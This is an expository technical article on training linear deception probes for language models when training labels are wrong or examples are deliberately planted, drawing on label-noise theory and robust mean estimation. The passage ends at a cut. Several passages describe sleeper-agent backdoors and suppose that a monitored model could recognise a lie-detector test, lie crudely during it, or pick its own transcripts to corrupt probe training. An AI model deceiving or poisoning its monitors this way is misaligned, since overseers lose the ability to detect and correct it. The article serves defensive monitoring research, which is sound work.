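# Training deception probes on contaminated data: what robust statistics guarantees and where it fails

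## How deception probes are trained and how their data can be wrong

A deception probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score how likely the model is to be deceiving someone. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and process them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The vector's length, written d, is 3,584 for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 8,192 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers train the probe on examples labeled "deceptive" or "honest". They hope the activations will help them detect lies that aren't apparent from the text.

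Researchers can't directly observe whether a model is lying, so they have to infer the labels, and some of their inferences are wrong. The contamination rate, η, is the fraction of training examples that are wrong or that someone planted to mislead the probe. The correct examples are called inliers. Robust statistics, a field that goes back to the 1960s, studies what one can still learn from such data.

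Probes appeal to AI companies mainly because they need little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only addition is the probe itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The best of these probes did about as well as a prompted language model with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also includes linear probes. Both systems look for misuse by the user, not deception by the model. Deception probes are still mainly a research tool. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims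 about what a model believes.

### From a response to an alarm

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. They start with about 200 simple true and false statements, such as the claim that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. They insert each statement twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the response text is the same, only the instruction can account for a difference in the activations. Other researchers let the model write its own responses, which is closer to real use, but they then have to work out which responses are deceptive.

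Next they run every example through Gemma 2 9B and record the activations at layer 20, about halfway up the network, which gives one vector per token. They then pool these vectors, here by averaging them, to get one vector per response. They leave out the last five tokens because the statement has turned out true or false by then, and the probe could learn to detect that instead of the intention to deceive.

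In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tried pooling by the maximum, the last token alone and a weighted average, as well as by a plain average. The choice matters most for long texts, where averaging can dilute the signal from one revealing sentence. Kramár and colleagues saw this dilution with long prompts and got better results by relying on the highest-scoring tokens.

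A linear probe consists of a direction w, a vector with d entries like the pooled vector x. Its score is the dot product w·x, perhaps plus a constant. The probe flags a response if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Cooney and colleagues choose τ so that the probe flags 1% of the responses in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of these settings and measured how much of the variation in performance each setting explained. The pair of instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the selection of tokens 0.6%. The instructions also define the labels, so most of the variation in performance comes from the part of the pipeline where the labels can go wrong.

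### Three ways to fit the direction

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the pooled activations of n training examples, and let yᵢ be +1 if example i carries the label "deceptive" and −1 if it carries the label "honest". Logistic regression with an L2 penalty picks the direction w and the constant c that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+c)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is large when examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The second term, the penalty, keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength (Natarajan and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best). The penalty matters because probes are often trained on fewer examples than they have dimensions. When n is no larger than d, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, however wrong the labels are, so perfect accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the labels are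 right.

The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation at all. It takes the average deceptive activation, μ_D, and the average honest one, μ_H, and uses the vector between them:

$$w=\Delta=\mu_D-\mu_H .$$

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) showed how little data a probe can need. The researchers studied sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to write insecure code or otherwise misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Sleeper agents are an example of model organisms, models given a bad behaviour so that researchers can test detectors on them. The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, attached the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one activation from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not, almost without error. They were rightly cautious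 about this result, because the best of 1,000 random directions did nearly as well, and they thought the way they had built in the trigger might have made the signal unusually strong.

The third probe corrects the difference of means for the spread of the data:

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta ,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after one subtracts from each its own class average. Statisticians know this as linear discriminant analysis. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ turns the probe away from directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to deception.

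Suppose, with made-up numbers, that d is 2 and Δ is (1, 3), and that within each class the coordinates are independent, with variances 1 and 9. The plain probe gives the coordinates weights 1 and 3, so it relies more on the noisier one. The corrected probe gives them weights 1 and 1/3. The average scores of the two classes are 1.10 within-class standard deviations apart under the plain probe and 1.41 apart under the corrected one.

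The best of these directions depends on the purpose. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared such probes on true and false statements and point out that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. If an unrelated feature overlaps with that direction, logistic regression tilts away to reduce the interference. The tilt helps classification on similar data, but the plain difference of means stays closer to the truth direction, and intervening along it had more influence on the model's outputs in their experiments. The correction also requires estimating and inverting Σ, which contains more than six million separate numbers for Gemma 2 9B. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate has no inverse, so practitioners must first add something to it, such as a small multiple of the identity matrix.

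Training sets range widely in size. Pairing each of 200 facts with two instructions gives about 400 examples. Marks and Tegmark mostly used sets of a few hundred to a few thousand statements, though one had nearly 32,000. Tyagi and Heimersheim deliberately used only one to ten examples of the behaviour they wanted to catch, alongside up to 1,750 ordinary ones. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a set of 163,016 transcripts for *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI. Linear probes are still usually trained on a few hundred to a few thousand examples, so n is often smaller than d.

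### Measuring a probe

Papers on deception probes often report two metrics. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC involves no threshold, so it doesn't measure how well the probe would work as an alarm. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of deceptive examples the probe flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of honest ones.

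AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate can give very different impressions of the same probe. If the activations in the two-dimensional example follow a normal distribution, the plain probe has an AUROC of 0.78 and the corrected one 0.84. Both look respectable, but recall at 1% false positives is only 11% for the plain probe and 18% for the corrected one. Among 100,000 responses of which 100 are deceptive, the corrected probe would catch 18 of the deceptive ones and raise 999 false alarms. For a monitor that watches for rare events, recall at a low false-positive rate is clearly the less misleading measure, but it is also more fragile because it depends on a threshold that may have been set on unsuitable data.

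### Where the wrong examples come from

Whether a label is wrong depends on how deception is defined. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues also look for statements that the model believes are false, without considering whether it intends to deceive. Under both definitions, an honest mistake is not deception, so a label based only on the text can be wrong even when every fact in the text has been checked.

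Many datasets label a response as deceptive if the prompt told the model to lie. These labels can be wrong because the model may ignore the instruction, or try to lie and state the truth by accident. A model playing a role may even temporarily believe the false claim it makes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) is stricter and counts a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive, answered incorrectly, and answers the same question correctly without that instruction. A verified example is one that has been checked by a more reliable method than the one used to label the rest of the data.

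When researchers insert the statements themselves, as in the blue whale procedure, the label correctly records which instruction the model received and is wrong only if someone reads it as a record of lying. In the experiments of *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained on instruction labels did not consistently rank actual lies above honest answers, and they still separated the two instructions on responses that contained no answer to lie about. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that developers present some of them as deception probes although the training data teaches them to detect lies.

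When there is no instruction to label by, researchers usually ask another language model to judge. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses instruction labels for deception that the prompts ordered and GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts for deception that the model produced without being told to. An automatic judge can label thousands of transcripts in an afternoon, but it has access only to what the model wrote, not to what the model believed. Its mistakes are also unlikely to be random. If it overlooks one misleading omission, it will probably overlook similar ones.

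Synthetic examples can be unrepresentative even when all their labels are right. Hollinsworth and colleagues made about 76% of the transcripts in the FAR.AI dataset by adding follow-up questions and answers to examples from older datasets. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write extra spam emails modelled on a few real ones. Doubling the number of examples improved their probes. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, apparently because the probes had begun to learn the generator's style, and some of the new emails were near copies of one another.

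Errors in public datasets spread because one benchmark often borrows its questions from another. Cooney and colleagues traced wrong labels in a lie-detection benchmark partly to wrong answers in the public question set it used. Errors can also come from outside contributors. Hollinsworth and colleagues encourage others to extend their dataset with new examples of deception. This is a sensible way to add variety, but the dataset's quality then depends on how well contributions are checked. Without checks, a contributor could deliberately add misleading examples.

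The last source is the monitored model itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that if only a misaligned model can produce examples of its own misbehaviour, people cannot easily verify that the examples are good or varied. Cooney and colleagues worry that a capable model might recognise a test of a lie detector, lie obviously during it, and save subtler lies for later. They knew of no study that had looked for this in lie detection, so it remains a conjecture, though they cite signs of strategic behaviour in other evaluations.

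### Models of contamination, from weakest to strongest

Theorists model bad data by specifying how an imaginary adversary may corrupt a dataset. A guarantee that holds against the worst possible errors also holds against accidental errors within the same limits. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys most of the standard models of bad data.

The mildest kind of label error is random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. An annotator who occasionally presses the wrong key, regardless of the transcript, produces this kind of noise. A classifier with true error rate R disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate η + (1 − 2η)R. This rate increases with R, so the more accurate of two classifiers still disagrees with the labels less often on average. At η = ½, the rate is the same for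 every classifier, and the labels carry no information.

Class-dependent flips allow a different error rate for each class. Let a be the share of examples labelled deceptive that are honest, and b the share labelled honest that are deceptive. Suppose researchers tell a model to lie 1,000 times and to be honest 1,000 times, and label each response by its instruction. If the model answers honestly in 200 of the cases where it was told to lie, and never lies when told to be honest, then a is 20% and b is zero. Diochnos instead calculates error rates by true class. Of the 1,200 honest responses, 200 are mislabelled, or 17%. The two conventions are easy to confuse, but under both, if the two rates add up to less than one, examples labelled deceptive are more likely to be deceptive than examples labelled honest. This holds even if one of the rates exceeds one half.

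Under Massart noise, the probability η(x) that a label is flipped can vary between examples, as long as it stays below a fixed bound that is less than one half. An automatic judge that mislabels 2% of plain falsehoods and 30% of half-truths can meet this condition, but one that mislabels a certain type of omission every time cannot, because the flip probability for those examples is 1. Judges tend to repeat their mistakes, so the condition is harder to meet than it looks.

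Huber contamination affects the examples themselves and not just the labels. The training data comes from the mixture

$$P=(1-\eta)X+\eta N ,$$

where X is the distribution of correct examples and N can be any distribution at all, fixed without regard to the particular correct examples drawn. A batch of near-identical synthetic dialogues in an otherwise good dataset is Huber contamination. Massart noise with bound η is a special case of it: let N consist of ordinary responses, and let it flip the label of response x with probability η(x)/η.

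Under malicious noise, an adversary gains control of each example with probability η and can replace it with any point and any label after seeing the earlier examples. For instance, researchers might hand out writing assignments at random, with one in twenty going to a hostile contributor who can read the earlier submissions. The contributor decides what to write but not which assignments to get.

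Nasty noise removes that last restriction. The adversary sees the complete dataset and then chooses which examples to replace, up to a fraction η of the total. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 transcripts contain subtle lies and η is 5%. A malicious adversary would on average get to overwrite two or three of those 50. A nasty one can replace all 50 with crude lies, leaving the probe no subtle ones to train on. A monitored model would have this kind of power if it could select among its own transcripts before anyone trained a probe on them. The same noise model is called strong contamination in work on estimating averages, and *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), a survey, uses it throughout.

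Nasty noise is at least as hard to handle as malicious noise at the same rate. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that how much harder depends on the setting. If an efficient algorithm has to work for every distribution of the data, tolerance of malicious noise carries over to nasty noise with only a modest loss of accuracy. If it has to work for only one fixed distribution, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise it can tolerate may be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

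Under any of these models, the breakdown point of an estimator is the contamination rate at which its error can no longer be bounded. The ordinary average has a breakdown point of zero. In a set of 1,000 activations, moving one activation by a distance L moves the average by L/1000, and L can be arbitrarily large. The difference-of-means probe is the difference between two such averages, so its breakdown point is also zero. The median of a list of numbers has a breakdown point of one half, because it stays within the range of the correct values as long as they are in the majority. But a bounded error can still be large. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that taking the median of each coordinate separately can produce an error that grows with η√d, and √d is about 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

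## Mislabelled examples: what happens to the probe's direction

When an example is mislabelled, its activation stays the same but counts towards the wrong class. How much this harms the probe depends more on whether the mislabelled examples resemble the rest of their true class than on how many there are.

### Errors that are random within each class

Suppose first that the mislabelled honest examples are a random sample of all honest ones, and likewise for the deceptive ones. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, describe this case by treating each labelled class as a mixture of the two true classes. The examples labelled deceptive then have the average (1 − a)μ_D + aμ_H, and those labelled honest have the average bμ_D + (1 − b)μ_H. Subtracting the second from the first gives

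$$\tilde{\Delta}=(1-a-b)(\mu_D-\mu_H)=(1-a-b)\Delta .$$

The difference-of-means probe gets shorter but keeps its direction. If 20% of the examples labelled deceptive are honest and all the honest labels are right, it keeps 80% of its length. The length makes no difference to how the probe ranks responses, because multiplying w by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number. Only when a + b reaches one does the signal vanish, and above one the probe points backwards. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, saw this pattern in real activations, where swapped labels mostly shortened the vector and barely turned it. (Errors in the test labels are a separate problem: they pull the measured AUROC towards one half.)

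The derivation is exact only for unlimited data. In a finite sample, chance differences between the two averages add an error to Δ, and mislabelling shrinks the signal without shrinking this error. Estimating the direction as well as with correct labels therefore takes 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many examples. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that activations have 3,584 independent coordinates with variance 1, that Δ has length 3, and that there are 200 examples with each label. The sampling error then typically has a length of about 6, twice that of Δ, so the probe points about 63° away from Δ even with perfect labels. With a + b = 0.4, the angle grows to 73°, and returning it to 63° would take 2.8 times as many examples. The sampling error would be smaller if the activations varied mainly along a few directions.

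The covariance-corrected probe, Σ⁻¹Δ, needs one more step because label errors also distort the estimate of Σ. They don't change the overall spread of the data, but they turn part of the gap between the classes into spread within them. The estimate becomes Σ + αΔΔᵀ, where ΔΔᵀ is a matrix that adds variance only along Δ. The number α equals pa(1 − a) + (1 − p)b(1 − b), where p is the share of training examples labelled deceptive. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after an addition of this kind:

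$$(\Sigma+\alpha\Delta\Delta^{\top})^{-1}=\Sigma^{-1}-\frac{\alpha\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}}{1+\alpha\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}.$$

Multiplying this by the shortened difference (1 − a − b)Δ gives the new probe:

$$\tilde{w}=\frac{1-a-b}{1+\alpha\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\;\Sigma^{-1}\Delta .$$

The fraction is a single number, so this probe keeps its direction too. In the earlier two-dimensional example, Δ is (1, 3) and the variances are 1 and 9. With a = 0.2, b = 0 and equal numbers of each label, the weights go from (1, 0.33) to (0.69, 0.23), still in a ratio of three to one. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ first doesn't affect the argument.

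Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, proved that the direction survives random flips when the classes are normally distributed, but found that the threshold usually doesn't. Linear discriminant analysis computes the threshold from the class averages and other estimates, which label errors bias. These effects cancel out if the classes are equally common, but otherwise they almost never do. In one of their examples, the rarer class makes up 10% of the data and each label flips with probability 30%. Their formula implies that, even with unlimited data, the classifier would catch fewer than one in six members of the rarer class, while the best possible classifier would catch nearly half. Researchers who set the threshold separately, as Cooney and colleagues do, avoid this particular problem.

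### What logistic regression loses

Logistic regression has no such general protection. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) consider random label flips with any probability between zero and one half, however small. For each probability, they construct four examples that a line separates perfectly, but the line that minimises the loss on the noisy labels misclassifies two of them. The theorem covers any smooth convex loss that falls towards zero as a correct answer becomes more confident, including the logistic loss.

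All four examples have the true label +1, and the classifier has no constant term. One example lies at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The direction w = (1, 0) classifies them all correctly. But when the example at (1, 0) appears with the wrong label, this w has a very large loss on it, because the loss grows with the confidence of a mistake. Turning w away from (1, 0) reduces that loss. The example at (γ, 5γ) turns w upwards, far enough that it misclassifies both examples at (γ, −γ). A constant term would solve this particular case, since every true label is positive, but it would not help if the data also included a mirror image of each point with the opposite label.

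*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) attributes the failure to the linear classifier, not the convex loss. On the same four points, the paper's algorithm finds the best classifier at any noise level if it can use decision trees or nearest neighbours. The paper is right about the theorem, but its solution doesn't help anyone who wants a linear probe.

The theorem describes a worst case, and activations may be much easier to handle. If each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance, logistic regression without a penalty also keeps its direction when label errors are random within each class. After rescaling, such data are symmetric around the line through the two class averages, so the minimum of a convex loss lies along that line. Asymmetric data can change the probe's direction, especially when they include mislabelled examples far out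 in the correct direction.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, studied a convex loss that avoids the problem. For a score t and a label y, their "unhinged" loss is simply

$$\ell(t,y)=1-yt .$$

The unhinged loss, ℓ(t, y) = 1 − yt, is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yt), without the floor at zero. For any score t, the unhinged losses for the two possible labels add up to 2. If each label flips with probability η < 1/2, the expected loss is therefore (1 − 2η)ℓ(t, y) + 2η. This is the clean loss times a positive constant, plus another constant, so the same w minimises both. Among convex losses, only linear ones like this give losses for the two labels that always add up to a constant.

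With an L2 penalty, the w that minimises the unhinged loss is proportional to the average of yx. When the classes are the same size, w is also proportional to the difference of means, so the simplest deception probe, which uses that difference as its direction, already minimises a noise-tolerant loss.

On data based on Long and Servedio's example, van Rooyen and colleagues found that the unhinged loss produced no errors with up to 40% of labels flipped. The hinge loss averaged 15% errors with 10% of labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped. But tolerating flipped labels can reduce accuracy when the labels are clean. On one of four public datasets, the unhinged loss led to 19% errors with clean labels, against 5% for the hinge loss, and the hinge loss did worse only once the flip rate reached 20%.

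*The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a more extreme example, with three points placed so that the unhinged loss misclassifies half of the data even when every label is correct. This loss rewards pushing a correctly classified example further from the boundary as much as fixing a mistake, so a few distant examples can outweigh many near ones. Random label flips then do no further damage, but only because the classifier was already performing at chance.

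A strong L2 penalty brings logistic regression closer to the difference of means, because it keeps scores near zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. For the hinge loss, van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty gives exactly the difference-of-means direction. If the penalised sum is written as it was earlier for logistic regression, λ must be at least nR², where n is the number of activations and R is the length of the longest one. For 400 activations scaled to length one, λ must be at least 400. An ordinary penalty such as λ = 1 is far below this, so it may not protect against label noise.

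### Correcting the loss

A researcher who knows the error rates can keep logistic regression and correct its loss. The correction uses rates by true class. Let ρ_D be the share of deceptive examples labelled honest, and ρ_H the share of honest examples labelled deceptive. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss ℓ with

$$\tilde{\ell}(t,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_D-\rho_H},$$

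where ρ_y is ρ_D for the label "deceptive" and ρ_H for "honest", and ρ₋y is the other rate. Averaged over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the original loss on the true label. For logistic regression it takes a simple form:

$$\tilde{\ell}(t,+1)=\log(1+e^{-t})-\frac{\rho_D\,t}{1-\rho_D-\rho_H},\qquad \tilde{\ell}(t,-1)=\log(1+e^{t})+\frac{\rho_H\,t}{1-\rho_D-\rho_H}.$$

The correction only adds a linear term to each part of the loss, so the loss stays convex and easy to minimise. In the earlier dataset of 800 lies and 1,200 honest responses, 200 of the honest ones are labelled "deceptive", so ρ_D is zero and ρ_H is one sixth. Each of the 1,000 examples labelled honest therefore gets an extra loss of 0.2t. If the errors are random, these extra terms cancel, on average, the upward pull on scores from the 200 wrong labels.

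The correction requires reasonable estimates of the error rates, which Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues chose by cross-validation in their experiments. It also magnifies sampling error as ρ_D + ρ_H approaches one. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the added linear terms let the total loss fall without limit, so the L2 penalty becomes essential.

The same paper analyses a simpler remedy, which gives mistakes on the two labels different weights. On synthetic data, both methods exceeded 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. But weighting is the weaker option for a linear probe. If the two flip rates are equal, the recommended weights are equal too, and the method reduces to ordinary logistic regression, which still fails on Long and Servedio's four-point example.

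### Errors that depend on the example

Real labellers probably make more mistakes on hard examples than on easy ones. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels if each example's chance of being mislabelled is below one half and doesn't depend on its true label. Their result assumes that the classifier's decision boundary can take any shape, so it may not hold for a linear probe, whose boundary must be flat.

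Linear classifiers have been much harder to learn under Massart noise, where each label's flip probability is at most η. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), researchers long didn't know whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error when η was only 1%. An algorithm published in 2019 achieved an error of η + ε, where ε can be made arbitrarily small with enough data.

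Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, greatly reduced the amount of data required. A halfspace is everything on one side of a linear boundary. They assume that some linear boundary separates the true classes perfectly and that, after scaling all activations to length one or less, no example lies within a distance γ of it. Their algorithm, the Perspectron, goes through the examples one at a time and updates w by

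$$w\leftarrow w+s\,c\,\frac{y\,x}{|w\cdot x|+\gamma},$$

where s is a step size. The factor c is 1 − η if the current w disagrees with the label and η if it agrees. With η = 0.1, a disagreement thus counts nine times as much as an agreement at the same distance from the boundary. The division by |w·x| + γ reduces the influence of examples far from the current boundary, which are the ones that mislead logistic regression in Long and Servedio's construction.

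The Perspectron needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, regardless of the number of dimensions. This matches the best known result for purely random flips. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 40,000 examples, compared with 80 million under the earlier bound for an algorithm that, like the Perspectron, returns a linear classifier. Deception probes are typically trained on far fewer than 40,000 examples.

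The guaranteed error also depends on the worst flip probability, not the average one. Suppose one example in ten is a half-truth, and a judge mislabels 30% of half-truths and 2% of everything else. The judge is wrong less than 5% of the time, but the theorem only guarantees that the probe disagrees with the judge's labels on at most about 30% of examples. Both Chandrasekaran and colleagues and *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) point to strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on η + ε in general. The obstacle is computing time. With unlimited computation, and η well below one half, learning under Massart noise would require hardly more examples than learning from clean labels.

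### Errors that follow a pattern

Systematic labelling errors can change the probe's direction, however much data there is. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first carrying the deception signal and the second measuring politeness. Of 1,000 lies, half are polite, at (2, 1), and half are blunt, at (2, −1). Of 1,000 honest answers, half are polite, at (0, 1), and half are blunt, at (0, −1). The true difference of means is Δ = (2, 0), which gives politeness no weight.

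Suppose an automatic judge labels every polite lie honest. The 500 examples still labelled deceptive have an average of (2, −1), and the 1,500 labelled honest have an average of (2/3, 1/3). The difference is (4/3, −4/3), so the probe has turned by 45° and gives a polite lie the same score as a blunt honest answer. If the judge had instead missed 500 lies at random, the difference would have been (4/3, 0), which is shorter than Δ but points in the same direction.

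More generally, let m be the average activation of the missed lies, and suppose no honest example is mislabelled. The labelled difference is then

$$\tilde{\Delta}=(1-b)\Delta-\left(b+\frac{\rho_D}{1-\rho_D}\right)(m-\mu_D).$$

The second term vanishes if the missed lies are typical of all lies. Otherwise it shifts the probe's direction away from the features that distinguish the missed lies from other lies. The formula doesn't depend on the number of examples, so more labels from the same judge make the estimate more precise without correcting this shift.

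Switching to another probe doesn't help here. The covariance-corrected probe and logistic regression also turn by 45°. Logistic regression with the corrected loss does too, even if the researcher supplies the right error rates, because the correction assumes that errors are random within each class.

No other method could recover the right direction from these labels alone, because a judge who misses every polite lie produces the same dataset as a perfect judge in a world where polite falsehoods are honest mistakes. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan require that, at every point in activation space, the probability of mislabelling a deceptive example and the probability of mislabelling an honest one add up to less than one. Polite lies violate this condition because the first probability is one.

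Milder patterns of mislabelling also turn the probe. If the judge misses 40% of the polite lies and makes no other mistakes, only 10% of all labels are wrong, and the errors count as Massart noise with η = 0.4. The difference-of-means probe still turns by 14°. The Perspectron's guarantee does apply here, provided the true classes have a margin, but it only bounds the error at about 40%.

### When deception is rare

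A low error rate can do serious damage if one class is much smaller than the other. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 honest examples and 100 deceptive ones, and an annotator mislabels a random 1% of the honest ones. About 99% of all labels are still right, but half of the 200 examples labelled "deceptive" are now honest. So a is 50%, which halves the length of the mean difference. Mislabelling 1% of the deceptive examples instead would change only one label.

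| Honest examples mislabelled | Share of the "deceptive" class that is wrong (a) | Correctly labelled lies that would estimate the direction equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 91 |
| 0.5% | 33% | 67 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 2% | 67% | 33 |
| 5% | 83% | 17 |

The last column accounts for both the shorter signal and the larger number of examples labelled deceptive. At an error rate of 1%, the mislabelling reduces precision as much as discarding half of the lies. To keep a below 10%, the annotator could mislabel at most about one in 900 honest examples.

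Guarantees about overall error are of little use when the classes are this lopsided. With η = 1% and ε = 1%, a classifier can disagree with up to 2% of the labels and still meet a Massart guarantee. A classifier that calls every response honest disagrees with 200 of the 10,100 labels, just under 2%, so it meets the guarantee while detecting no deception.

The damage is worse if the mislabelled honest examples have something in common. Suppose all 100 are passages of fiction that the annotator mistook for lies, and let m now be their average activation. The labelled difference is then nearly ½Δ + ½(m − μ_H), so the probe learns to detect fiction as much as deception. If m − μ_H has the same length as Δ and is perpendicular to it, the probe's direction rotates by 45°, even though 99% of the labels are correct.

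## Planted examples: robust estimates of the class averages

A mislabelled example still has the activation of a real response, but a planted one can have any activation. The difference-of-means probe is the easiest to protect against planted examples because it depends only on the two class averages. Accurate estimates of these averages give an accurate direction.

From here on, η is the contamination rate within a class. As with mislabelled examples, this rate can be much higher than the rate in the whole dataset if the class is small.

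### Why discarding distant examples fails

A single extremely distant activation can ruin an average, but it is easy to find and delete. Planted examples at an ordinary distance are harder to deal with. Suppose the correct activations in a class follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of 4,096 independent coordinates. The squared distance of an activation from the class average is then a sum of 4,096 terms that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √4,096 = 64. Nearly all correct activations lie between 62 and 66 units from the average.

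Suppose 5% of the class are planted examples that all sit at the same point, 64 units from the true average. A rule that deletes examples by distance must either keep all of them or delete most of the correct ones too. If kept, the planted examples move the average by 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 units. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that when a fraction η of the examples is planted this way, the average shifts by about η√d, so the error grows with the number of dimensions d in the activations.

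Correct and planted examples both lie 64 units from the average, but the planted ones all lie in the same direction. A correct activation's distance is spread over thousands of coordinates, and along any line chosen in advance it is typically only about one unit from the average. If the planted examples had pointed in random directions, their effects on the average would mostly have cancelled out. So an estimator doesn't need to find every planted example, only groups that shift the average in the same direction.

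Replacing the average with a median doesn't solve the problem. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples, can also have an error of order η√d. The Tukey median, a point chosen to be central along every direction at once, reduces the error to order η for normal data. But it is NP-hard to compute, and a related method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe takes time that grows like 2^d.

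According to *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016), every known polynomial-time estimator had an error of order η√d until two new algorithms improved on it. One reduced the error to order η√log d, and the other to order η√log(1/η), which doesn't depend on the dimension d.

### The spectral filter

The algorithms that avoid the factor √d use the fact that planted examples cannot move the average far without also increasing the variance in that direction. If a fraction η of the examples moves the average by δ in some direction, those examples must lie about δ/η away in that direction on average, so they add roughly η(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance along it. If 5% of the examples move the average by 0.5, they add about 5 to a variance that should be 1. The cluster 64 units away raises the variance to about 196.

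Finding the direction with the greatest variance doesn't require knowing which examples are planted. It is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, built a usable algorithm on this idea, known as a filter. For a deception probe, one would run it on each class separately:

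1. Compute the average μ̂ and the covariance matrix of the examples that remain.
2. Find the top eigenvector v and its eigenvalue.
3. If the eigenvalue is no larger than correct examples could plausibly produce, stop and return μ̂.
4. Otherwise, give each example x the score (v·(x − μ̂))², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove examples with high scores and return to step 1.

In the example, v points almost exactly at the planted cluster. The average has moved 3.2 units towards the cluster, so each planted example lies 60.8 units from the average along v and scores about 3,700, while a typical correct example scores about 11. One round removes the whole cluster, and if the class has many more examples than dimensions, the top eigenvalue falls back to about 1.

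Planted examples closer to the class average are harder to remove because their scores overlap with those of correct examples, so the filter has to remove some correct examples too. Diakonikolas and Kane note that an earlier method's error grew with the logarithm of the dimension because it removed only outliers. The analysis of the filter requires only that the filter remove more planted examples than correct ones on average.

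The filter's rule for removing examples depends on how the correct examples are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, very few lie far from their mean in any direction, so the filter can look for a distance beyond which there are several times as many examples as a normal distribution would have there, and remove everything beyond it. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane analyse, more than two thirds of the removed examples are planted.

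If the correct examples have heavier tails, a large score is weaker evidence that an example is planted, so the filter removes examples at random. It removes each example in the highest-scoring fraction η with probability proportional to its score. Whenever the top eigenvalue is too large, planted examples account for at least half of the total score in this group, so on average the filter removes at least as many planted examples as correct ones.

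Each round removes the example with the highest score, so the process must end. With probability at least two thirds, the filter removes no more than a fraction 6η of the correct examples in total. Lowering the weights of suspicious examples instead of deleting them makes the procedure deterministic, but this version may need as many rounds as there are planted examples. The randomized versions usually needed only a few rounds on real datasets.

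### Stability

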